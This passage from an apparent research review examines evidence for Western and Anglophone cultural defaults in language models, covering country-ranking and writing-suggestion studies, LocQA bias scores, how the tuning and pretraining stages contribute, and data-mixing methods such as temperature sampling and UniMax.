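Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *The silicon gaze*, sending 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o mini between March and May 2025. Each question asked the model to choose between two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The instructions told it to answer with only a name and added, "You have to pick one." The questions covered 311 kinds of comparison, from safety and corruption to bread and beauty, and included 197 countries and territories, as well as states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few countries.

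The researchers asked about every pair of countries twice, with the order reversed, because for some questions the model always chose the first country. For 197 countries, this takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. A country gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders and lost a point for each rival that beat it in both. Split results counted as zero, so scores could range from −196 to 196.

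The model ranked rich countries highly on many questions. When asked where people are "smarter", it put high-income countries near the top, along with China and India, and most African countries near the bottom, with Chad last. It ranked France first for both artistic people and bread. The pattern also appeared within countries. In Brazil, the model ranked people in São Paulo as smarter than people in Amazonas or Maranhão. When it ranked neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro by the beauty of their residents, it placed whiter and richer areas higher.

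Some of the results don't fit a simple preference for the West. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria both scored highly for music. A country's wealth and its reputation in English-language media seem to explain the rankings better than whether it is Western.

These rankings probably exaggerate how strongly the model held its preferences. The score counts wins and ignores margins, so a country that narrowly beat every rival would get the maximum. The researchers also set the temperature to 0.1, at which an option with a 60% probability wins about 98% of the time. They forbade neutral answers too, and GPT-4o's apparent preferences between countries disappeared in an earlier test that allowed "no preference". When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria. But the countries it listed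 were all rich and mostly Western, so the forced choice doesn't fully explain the bias.

The study tested only one small model, and only in English. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it cost a twentieth as much as GPT-4o. They compared the two models on only one question, about which countries are friendlier to LGBTQ+ people, and the answers differed in 3% of cases. This comparison gives little evidence of whether larger or newer models would rank countries the same way for intelligence or bread.

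The cause of the rankings is even less certain. Kerche and colleagues suggest that places with little accessible text rank low, but also that scarce text can raise a country's rank when one favourable association dominates that text, as with Persian poetry. An explanation that covers both outcomes is hard to test, and the researchers describe their discussion as interpretive. They did not correlate the rankings with other measures of the countries. The evidence therefore does not fully support the title of the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026). The study found that the model's answers often follow existing inequalities, but to show that the model amplifies them, the researchers would have had to compare the size of the inequalities in its answers with the size of the existing ones.

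### Writing with suggestions

A model's defaults matter more if they change what people write. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each wrote four short pieces in English, three about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A randomly chosen 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, and could accept them by pressing a key.

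The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, the first festival was always Christmas, and the first celebrity was almost always Western.

To compare the essays, the researchers used another OpenAI model to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents a text's meaning and style. The similarity of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

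$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Between Indian and American essays on the same topic, the average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them, a little under half a standard deviation. Essays by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less.

This rise doesn't show which group's essays changed. The researchers therefore compared essays written with suggestions in each country with essays written without them in the other. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, and American essays towards unaided Indian ones by 0.12. Both effects are small, but the larger is the one we would expect if the model defaulted to Western writing.

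Part of that difference may be due to how much each group used the tool. Suggestions supplied 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans'. Even a culturally neutral assistant might change the writing of its heavier users more. The comparisons are also not independent. The 53 people without suggestions yielded 2,784 pairs of essays, but each essay appears in many pairs, so the evidence is less precise than it would be with that many independent observations.

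In a separate, more persuasive test, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an essay's embedding whether its writer was Indian or American. It was right for 90.6% of essays written without suggestions and 83.5% of those written with them. For the emails, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the people who had suggestions, so the classifier could hardly tell their emails apart. Corrected grammar is unlikely to be the main reason for these drops, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups.

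There is much less evidence that suggestions changed what people said they liked. Christmas was chosen as a festival by similar proportions of Indians without suggestions (3 of 24) and with them (5 of 36). With suggestions, Indian celebrities fell from 54% to 44% of choices and sushi rose from no essays to three, but the samples are too small for these changes to be reliable. The style of the essays may have changed more. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi, while an essay written with suggestions focused on family gatherings, happiness and warmth.

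In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, Indians finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, and the time saved did not differ significantly between them. Indians accepted more suggestions and edited them more often to get this benefit. Agarwal and colleagues also concluded that Americans gained more efficiency from the tool, but this is true only per accepted suggestion.

### What users report

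*Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey by the AI company Cohere, which received 81 responses from people in at least 22 countries. Of those whose main language was not English, 89.5% said they switched to another language when using AI, usually English, mainly because they expected better answers. Among all respondents, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10.

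Cohere has a commercial interest in this result because it develops multilingual models and promotes one of them to businesses in *Customer Feedback Aggregation*. The sample is a bigger problem, because it means the percentages can't be applied to users in general. Cohere recruited volunteers through social media and research communities. About half of them worked in technology or engineering and mostly used AI there for coding, and programmers often work in English anyway. People who had bad experiences may also have been more likely to answer a survey about culture.

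The individual complaints are still useful because they include different kinds of failure. Someone in Egypt asked in English what a wedding costs and got figures unrelated to Egyptian society, which is what a Western default would produce. Someone in Croatia could not find out in a regional dialect whether a tram was running, although similar questions about Toronto worked in English. That looks more like missing knowledge of a language or place. A German complained about errors of formality and grammatical gender, so people in Western countries can have this problem too.

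### Why do models choose Japan?

A test that offers only Arab and Western answers can't show whether a model defaults to some other culture. *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) uses 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, with a placeholder where a country would normally be. The researchers told models to choose the place themselves, from anywhere in the world, and asked the questions in 24 languages. GPT-4o mini then identified the places in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample that the researchers checked.

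All eight models mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. Apart from these, the most common choices were Japan and the United States:

| Model | Chose a country where the language is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
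| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

The two right-hand columns leave out questions in a country's own language, which exaggerates Japan's lead. Japan has 13,261 mentions in total and the United States 9,518, but 2,893 of Japan's come from questions in English, for which the table doesn't count the United States. Without the questions in English and Japanese, the totals are 10,368 and 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the 22 remaining languages. "Obsessed" is therefore too strong for most languages. It fits the English results better, since models mentioned Japan 27 times per 100 questions, compared with 31 for all the countries where English is official combined.

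The result still counts against the idea that models divide the world into the West and everywhere else, because Japan was far more prominent than France, Italy, Germany or the United Kingdom. The rankings also varied by subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth on politics and history.

But choosing Japan as an example is different from assuming that the user lives there. A model might pick Japan because Japanese culture is distinctive and widely discussed in English, and still assume American law when someone asks about the drinking age. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) reports that models "default overwhelmingly to Anglophone cultures" when a prompt names no culture. Asking a model to choose a place probably measures which cultures it uses as examples, while a prompt that doesn't mention place is closer to measuring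 which culture it assumes.

Models can also misrepresent prominent cultures. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared models' advice with people's answers to the World Values Survey. Advice for Japanese users was closer to an old stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-oriented than to the secular, modernising country in the survey. The gap remained without the questions about marriage and gender. Advice for German users, by contrast, was more individualistic than the survey answers.

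Other recent work finds that the cultural default varies with the model and the language. Miao and colleagues asked questions with no correct answer and measured how often a model's answer changed when the user added "I am from" and a country. Few changes would suggest that the model's default was already close to that country's culture. The United States was not the closest country for any model. It was the furthest for one Qwen and one Gemma model, while China was the furthest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The margins of error for individual countries are wide, so the exact order is unreliable, but the results give no sign of a general American default on such questions.

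Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 everyday questions in English and 100 in Chinese, on subjects such as food and etiquette (*Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*). Asking in Chinese shifted the bias towards East Asia instead of removing it, which fits models' tendency to choose countries where the language is official. The size of the bias is very uncertain, however, because the answers were rated by other models, whose ratings differed widely. For the same English answers from GPT-4o, the share rated unbiased was 10% with one judge model and 99% with another.

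In everyday tasks, the evidence for a Western default is strongest when a user writes in English and gives no sign of where they are. When a user writes in another language, models often default to countries where people speak it, and their answers may be stereotyped or wrong without being Western. This affects how developers should define the groups they want to serve better. If they count only "Western" and "non-Western" answers, a model could appear to improve by talking more about Japan, with no benefit to users in Chad.

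## Which stage of training produces the Western default?

A developer who wants to reduce the Western default has to decide which data to change. If pretraining causes it, the developer may have to collect a lot more text and train again from the start. If instruction or preference tuning causes it, a much smaller dataset might be enough. Some errors may come from the way a language is written, and more data might not fix those.

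### Four explanations

The usual explanation is that the bias comes from the mix of pretraining text. If so, base models should already have it, and changing the mix should change its strength.

Another possibility is that knowledge transfers too freely from English. Multilingual models get much of their knowledge from English text and reuse it in other languages. That helps with chemistry, where the answer is the same everywhere, but not with emergency numbers, which vary by country. If transfer is the problem, models should often give the English speaker's answer even when they have learned the local one. Training that aligns languages more closely should also make local answers rarer.

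If tuning is responsible, tuned models should be more biased than their base models. If features of the language are responsible, errors should cluster on particular words and mostly disappear when the same text is in English.

These explanations can all be partly true, and most studies can't separate them because they compare finished models, which differ in many ways. *DiSCo* (2026), for example, tested six tuned models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, on choices among 12 cultures, with no information about the user. The models chose Britain or the United States about 35% of the time, twice the rate that equal treatment would give. The paper attributes this to imbalanced training data because the pattern was consistent across models, but similar tuning methods could also produce that consistency. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment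 Divergence in Large Language Models*, found that Western models favoured autonomy and Chinese ones harmony. They attributed this to pretraining and human feedback together, but comparing Western and Chinese models can't show how much each stage contributed. Experiments that change only the data are much better evidence, but they are rarer.

### Does tuning add bias?

The most detailed comparison of base and tuned models uses LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues at Google Research of which country a model assumes. It has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the national emergency number, the legal drinking age and the shape of a stop sign. Bilingual annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the answers for 49 language-country pairs (Switzerland, for instance, counts once for French and once for German). The questions are factual, so the objection that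 value surveys themselves create a Western lean doesn't apply.

The 32 models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. The main test gave each model only the question, without naming a country or adding instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out the answers that each response offered as correct, and its judgements matched human judgements in 92% of a sample of 80.

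For a language $L$ spoken in a set of countries $C_L$, the US-bias score is

$$B_{US}(L) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[u_q \in M(q,L)\big] - \frac{1}{|Q|\,|C_L|}\sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{c \in C_L}\mathbf{1}\big[u_q = a_{q,c}\big]$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $u_q$ is the American answer, $M(q,L)$ is the set of answers in the model's response, and $a_{q,c}$ is the correct answer for country $c$. The first term is the share of responses that included the American answer. The second is the share that would include it by coincidence, as with Indonesia's drinking age. Averaged over the 11 languages other than English, coincidence would produce the American answer 26% of the time, and the models gave it 50% of the time. The average score was therefore 0.24. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

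The score does not distinguish between replacing the local answer with the American one and adding the American one to it. A model that gave the right local answer to every question but always mentioned the American answer too would score 0.74, the same as a model that gave only American answers. Additions (17.5% of responses) were far more common than replacements (6.5%). In another 8.7%, the model favoured an American answer that was also valid for some speakers of the language, such as 911, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain.

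The bias also varied by subject. On questions about the state and the country's infrastructure, models gave the American answer 41% of the time, against the 10% expected by coincidence. On law, which only three questions covered, the figures were 59% and 54%. On questions about language, such as how many forms a verb has, they were 69% and 46%. The "American" answer to the language questions is the answer for English, so these results are evidence of transfer from English but little evidence of bias towards the United States.

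To test the effect of instruction tuning, Mor-Lan and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of about a dozen open models, with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt began with three solved examples whose answers don't depend on location, such as 2 + 2, so that the base models would give short answers. In every model family, the tuned versions had higher US-bias scores. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, with or without tuning.

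This is weaker evidence that tuning adds bias than it first appears, because tuned models also listed more answers per question. The increase in the number of answers had a correlation of 0.95 with the increase in the US-bias score. One American answer anywhere in a list counts in full, so a model's score can rise just because it lists more answers. If a Korean asks for "my" international dialling code, getting the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan is a much smaller problem than getting only the American code, because the list includes the right answer.

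Mor-Lan and colleagues argue that the lists are biased because models keep adding the United States as the extra country. This is plausible, but LocQA can't establish it. The judge model had only the answers for countries where people speak the language, plus the American answer, so it couldn't record that a response in Korean also mentioned Japan. In languages with only one country in the test, such as Hebrew and Italian, an extra answer it recorded would usually have to be the American one, so part of the 0.95 correlation probably comes from the test's design. Comparing only each model's first answer, or only outright replacements, would be a fairer test of whether tuning makes models' answers more American.

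Among countries that share a language, models tend to favour the populous ones. Mexico and Spain get more than their share of Spanish answers, while Honduras and Bolivia get less. Tuning generally reduced this imbalance too. Longer lists may also explain this reduction, but the correlation was only 0.47, which could easily be chance with so few models.

Two other studies found that bias increases during tuning, although neither measured the Western default itself. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) measured many kinds of bias after each stage of training. The biased share was 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after instruction tuning, 46.2% after direct preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Part of the bias present after pretraining hardly changed afterwards, and nearly all the growth was in the rest. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026)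 compared base and tuned versions of four models with 7 billion to 12 billion parameters. It measured directional preference between cultures on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. The base models scored 0.51 to 0.55 and the tuned ones 0.60 to 0.74. The paper concludes that tuning strengthens an existing preference, but the base models' preference was very weak.

### How much culture is in the tuning data?

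If tuning does make models more Western, the tuning data should help explain why. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label 5.6 million texts, mostly from public training datasets. The labels recorded whether a text had cultural content, such as a festival, a local dish or a rule of etiquette, and which country it concerned.

| Stage | Dataset | Share with cultural content |
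|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12% |
| Preference tuning | UltraFeedback | 18% |
| Training in reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Much of the drop comes from mathematics, which rarely has any cultural content and made up 42% of the labelled instruction data and 89% of the reasoning data. But the share also fell within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it went from 88% in pretraining to 49% in instruction tuning and 36% in preference tuning.

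The size of the drop is doubtful, however. The researchers labelled whole documents from the pretraining data but only the prompts from the later stages, and a long document has more chances to mention something cultural. They also sampled 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the other languages, a much more even mix than a developer would normally use. Human annotators often disagreed about what counted as culture. Their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57, depending on the language, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

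India appeared more often than any other country in the cultural texts, in both the pretraining and the instruction data. This doesn't fit the idea that tuning data is almost entirely about the West. But counting explicit mentions may miss Western assumptions. A request for help with a wedding budget mentions no culture, yet the example answer could still assume an American wedding. Sahu and colleagues did not label the answers, where such assumptions would appear.

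In a small experiment, they also further tuned Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on only the prompts with cultural content. Accuracy rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5 on mathematics. Training on all the data with the labels attached raised accuracy on norms by 8 points over the same training without labels, but accuracy on everyday knowledge still fell by 1 point. So a shortage of explicitly cultural prompts during tuning is probably not the main reason models lack this knowledge.

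### Errors that come from the language

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, looked for causes in Arabic itself. They extended the earlier Arabic test of missing words to 58,086 names of Arab and Western people, places, foods and other things, and translated everything into English. This let them give a model the same passage in both languages and ask it to pick out the name. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B:

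| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Drinks | 82.7% | 78.2% | 99.1% | 97.7% |

The large gaps in Arabic almost vanish in English. A lack of exposure to Arab culture could explain this pattern only if the missing exposure was specifically in Arabic. But accuracy was highest for names that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times in a large web collection and dropped for names that appeared more than a million times, so the models did not do best on the names most common in Arabic text.

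Many of these very common names are also ordinary words. The name of the dish makloube, for example, is also the Arabic adjective for "flipped". On frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, even models with 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models got close to 90% on place names without one. Western names rarely have this problem, because they are usually transliterated into Arabic. Words from other languages that use the Arabic script cause similar confusion. The name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane, for instance, is also the Persian word for "weight".

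How models split text into tokens may make this worse. A common word often gets a single token, so the model starts from the same representation whether the word means a town or an adjective. Models did worst on place names that were a single token. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which contain more such tokens, did worse than models with medium-sized ones.

None of this involved changing a model's training. Naous and Xu also used a public web collection as a stand-in for the real training data, which developers keep secret. Their counts include every use of a word, so they don't measure how often the training data mentioned the dish or the town. The comparison between Arabic and English is still convincing for this task, but failing to recognise a name is different from assuming that the user is American. When the same study had models fill in a missing word, they favoured Western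 food and drink even in passages that called for Arab ones. They did this in English as well as Arabic, and double meanings in Arabic can't explain the English result.

### Does English knowledge crowd out local answers?

Developers often try to make a model equally capable in every language, by bringing its internal representations of different languages closer together. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, tested whether this comes at the expense of local answers. They started from a base version of Google's Gemma with 12 billion parameters and applied four methods in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

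- Tuning on 6,000 English requests and answers, machine-translated into all six languages.
- The same tuning, alternating with training that pulls together the model's representations of sentences that are translations of each other.
- Training the model to prefer an answer in the language of the question over the same answer in another language.
- Pushing the model's internal activity towards the pattern it has for English, with no retraining.

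All four methods generally improved accuracy on academic questions that have the same answer everywhere, by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average. They all reduced accuracy on a version of BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge, from which the researchers had removed the country names. The third method reduced it the most, by 3.4 points, and the first reduced it the least.

This is an experiment rather than a comparison of finished models, so it is good evidence that these methods cause some loss of local answers. The reason is less clear. The retraining answers were translated from English, so they may have taught the model English speakers' content in six languages. Answers written by native speakers might not cause this loss. The fourth method used no such answers and still reduced accuracy, which suggests that closeness to English itself contributes to the loss. But the losses are small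 compared with the gap of more than 10 points that Veselovsky and colleagues usually found.

That gap compares English questions that name the country with local-language questions that don't, so a model that reads Bengali badly would have a large gap even if it had no Western default. The largest gap, 68 points, was for a small Aya model in Bengali, and poor Bengali may account for some of it.

A second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues avoids this problem. Like Han and colleagues' fourth method, it adds a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity:

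$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x), \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that represents prompt $x$ at one layer of the model, $D^+$ and $D^-$ are two sets of prompts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Han and colleagues used English prompts for $D^+$ and their translations for $D^-$, which pushes the model towards English. Veselovsky and colleagues pushed the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 towards a local culture, for example by using prompts that mentioned the country for $D^+$ and prompts that didn't for $D^-$. The model then gave more local answers to prompts that named no country. A vector from one task, such as choosing a likely name, also worked on another, such as choosing a city, and there were signs that a single vector could work for several cultures.

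Like GPT-4o with the pumpkin, the model had learned many of the local answers but wasn't using them. Naming the country in the prompt made stories more alike and more stereotyped, while steered stories stayed as varied as those from ordinary prompts and were less stereotyped.

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) recovered knowledge by retraining. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B the same cultural questions several times in English and in a local language, and noted which language gave more consistent answers. They then translated the most typical answer in that language into the other language and trained the model on it. Accuracy on BLEnD's English questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, although the training used no correct answers from outside the model. When the researchers picked the answers at random, accuracy still reached about 56%, so some of the gain came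 from the format of the training.

Soegeng and colleagues found that, before the extra training, Llama scored higher in the local language than in English for only three of the 14 non-English-speaking regions: Spain, Mexico and South Korea. Only those three results support the idea they started from, that models store cultural knowledge in the local language and fail to retrieve it in English. For Ethiopia, Llama scored 41% in English and 4% in Amharic, and the training reduced the Amharic score to under 2%. The model's main problem in languages like Amharic is poor command of the language.

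In another LocQA test, the prompt named the country, as in "Locale: Mexico". Among models that were right more than 70% of the time, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors. They didn't necessarily make more of these errors in total, but the result suggests that this kind of error is among the last to disappear as models improve.

### What happens when the pretraining mix changes?

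The clearest tests of the pretraining explanation come from vision-language models, which handle both images and text. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built six of these from two language models with 7 billion parameters each. Both language models had been trained on about 2 trillion tokens, mostly English for Llama 2 and a balanced mix of English and Chinese for Baichuan 2. The researchers connected both to the same image system and trained them on the same pictures, with captions in English, Chinese or both. They measured bias as performance on Western examples divided by performance on East Asian ones, so 1 means no bias.

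One task was to name the emotion that a painting evokes. On paintings that English speakers felt positively about and Chinese speakers negatively, or the reverse, the bias with Chinese prompts was 2.47 for the model built on Llama 2 and 1.23 for the one built on Baichuan 2. With English prompts, it was 3.45 for the Llama 2 model and 2.71 for the Baichuan 2 model. On factual questions about pictures, with Chinese prompts, it was 1.50 and 1.17, respectively.

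Ananthram and colleagues attribute the difference to the language mix in pretraining, but they used two existing language models and did not set the mix themselves. The models came from different developers and had already been instruction-tuned, so a difference in tuning could be part of the explanation. Including Chinese text in training doesn't guarantee Chinese views either, since some Chinese-built models match Chinese survey respondents poorly. The researchers did control the captions. Unexpectedly, adding Chinese captions to English ones made the Baichuan 2 model more Western when the prompts were in English, raising its bias across all the paintings from 1.98 to 3.40. The model seems to have learned to link each language more tightly to the reactions of its speakers.

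In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind controlled the mix of training data. They trained models from scratch to match images with captions, on 10 billion image-caption pairs from the web. One version used only pairs with English captions, the usual practice. Another used pairs in all languages. A third used the same pairs as the second, with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained each version three times, and the table gives average accuracy.

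| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Household objects in 63 countries | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, a standard test with mostly Western images | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

Here the data caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The translated version was trained only on English text, like the first version, but still did better on images from around the world. The improvement came from the wider range of places and things in the data, so the number of languages in a training set may be a poor guide to how much of the world it covers.

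Pouget and colleagues also varied the order of the data. They trained some models half on English pairs and half on translated worldwide pairs. Models trained on the worldwide data last recognised 48.3% of the landmarks, and those trained on the English data last recognised 45.3%. On ImageNet the order had the opposite effect, with scores of 68.1% when the worldwide data came last and 70.7% when the English data did. Later data can therefore undo much of the effect of earlier data, at least when it makes up half of the training. Instruction tuning, however, is a far smaller share of training and teaches a different kind of task.

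These models recognise objects and landmarks rather than answer questions about the drinking age, so they can't show which country a chatbot would assume. In the nearest equivalent for text, Mukherjee and colleagues trained some small news models on a single continent and others on all four continents in their collection. Every model was trained on 41.9 billion tokens, so only the mix differed. The single-continent models consistently predicted news from their own continent better than news from elsewhere. This confirms that the mix shapes what a text model learns, but the study measured how well the models predicted articles, and the models had at most 1 billion parameters.

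To find out how much each stage contributes to the Western default itself, researchers would have to pretrain text models on several data mixes, tune them all the same way, and ask them questions like LocQA's before and after tuning. None of these studies did that. For now, the experiments give developers more reason to widen the range of places in their pretraining data than to expect tuning alone to fix the default.

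## How does targeted sampling choose what data to add?

A developer who wants a model to learn more about under-represented places can collect new data or use existing data more often. Only new data can supply facts that the existing text lacks, but collecting it costs much more than reuse, so the developer needs a way to decide where to spend the money. Most research on both methods treats languages as the groups and measures how well a model predicts text or answers general questions, so its results are better evidence about missing knowledge than about the Western default.

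### Drawing small groups more often

The standard way to reuse data is temperature sampling. If group $i$ supplies a share $p_i$ of the available text, the developer draws from it during training with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\,a}}{\sum_j p_j^{\,a}}$$

With an exponent $a$ of 1, each group is sampled in proportion to its data, and with an exponent of 0, all groups are sampled equally. The temperature is $1/a$. A higher temperature evens out the groups' sampling probabilities, just as the temperature setting described earlier evens out the probabilities of a model's possible answers.

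Suppose three languages have 900 billion, 90 billion and 10 billion tokens of text, or 90%, 9% and 1% of the total, and the training run is 1,000 billion tokens long:

| Exponent $a$ | Largest language | Middle language | Smallest language | Passes through the smallest corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 80% | 16% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 22% | 7% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 28% | 15% | 15 |
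| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33 |

With an exponent of 0.3, the model reads the smallest corpus about 15 times and never sees 37% of the largest.

*UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several older multilingual models, which correspond to exponents of 0.7 for mBERT and 0.3 for XLM-R and mT5. Real collections are far more uneven than the example. In mC4, the web collection behind mT5, English has over 92,000 times as much text as Yoruba. With an exponent of 0.3, a run of a trillion tokens would repeat the text of the smallest languages more than 100 times. The same exponent applies to every language, so one that balances English and Chinese well may repeat the Yoruba text far too often.

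### What repetition costs

The first time a model trains on a text, most of what it learns also helps with other texts. On later passes it increasingly memorises the exact wording, which improves its predictions of that text but not of new ones. Eventually its predictions of new text get worse, which is called overfitting. In an extreme example from *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a model trained only on one small corpus for 100 passes. Its loss on unseen text was lowest at pass 16 and rose steadily from there.

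Text can be repeated more times and still be useful when the rest of the training mix is new. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, report more than 2,000 training runs at Apple on models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, they mixed a limited amount of German with unlimited English. The best number of passes through the German text grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The usual rule of thumb is about four, but it comes from experiments in which all the data repeats. Results were similar for French and Swahili.

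The number of passes over the German data mattered more than German's share of the mix. With 50 million German tokens, the best share was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model about five times larger, which trained for longer. Both shares amount to roughly 20 passes.

To describe the falling value of repeats, Sedova and colleagues use a formula from earlier work. If a corpus has $D$ tokens and the model reads it $r$ times, it is worth

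$$D\left[1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right]$$

tokens of fresh text, where $r_1$ is a constant estimated from training runs. If $r_1$ were 10, four passes would be worth 3.6 fresh ones and 15 passes would be worth 8.5, and no number of passes would be worth more than 11. This expression only levels off, whereas a real model can get worse.

On these results, the 15 passes in the example are near the top of the useful range. But larger models overfit after fewer passes, and the strongest current models are far larger than any in the study, so 15 could be too many for them.

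Adding fresh English text may also do more than delay overfitting. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) trained models with up to 1.43 billion parameters on scarce Arabic text, and adding English helped more than searching for better training settings. But the added English may not reduce the Western default. Han and colleagues' experiments suggested that knowledge carried over from English can displace local answers, so a model could get better at Arabic without getting better at giving answers that fit Egypt.

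### Capping the repeats

UniMax, the method that Chung and colleagues propose, divides training as evenly as possible between languages but limits the number of passes through each one. It starts with the smallest language and works upwards. Take the same three languages and a cap of four passes:

1. An even split would give each language 333 billion tokens. Four passes through the smallest corpus supply only 40 billion, so it gets 40 billion.
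2. That leaves 960 billion for two languages, or 480 billion each. The middle language can supply only 360 billion, so it gets 360 billion.
3. The largest language gets the remaining 600 billion, which is less than one pass through its text.

The largest, middle and smallest languages make up 60%, 36% and 4% of training, compared with 57%, 28% and 15% under temperature sampling with an exponent of 0.3. The cap mostly moves training from the smallest language to the middle one.

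Chung and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters and tested them on questions that native speakers had written in nine languages. UniMax had the best average score at every size. English made up 47.7% of the training under natural proportions and about 1% under UniMax, yet the model trained on natural proportions was only 1% better in English. In a longer run with a smaller model, the scores were 81.2 for natural proportions, 82.8 for an exponent of 0.3 and 83.1 for UniMax. Most of the improvement therefore came from moving away from natural proportions, and UniMax's cap added little. The cap may matter more for larger models, because overfitting on Yoruba became obvious only at the largest size.

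Developers have since reached different conclusions. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025) used a version of UniMax with a cap of six passes. The team behind Gamayun, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, tried and rejected both UniMax and temperature sampling. According to *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 cut perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.55 to 3.22 for a language with little data, but raised it from 7.47 to 8.42 for one of the large languages. The team cared more about the large languages, so it didn't draw the small ones more often.

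This conflict is less severe when developers can train on more text instead of dividing up a fixed amount. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages began to worsen once English made up more than about 40%. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages did not worsen even with English at 60%. So the amount of text in a language mattered more than its share.

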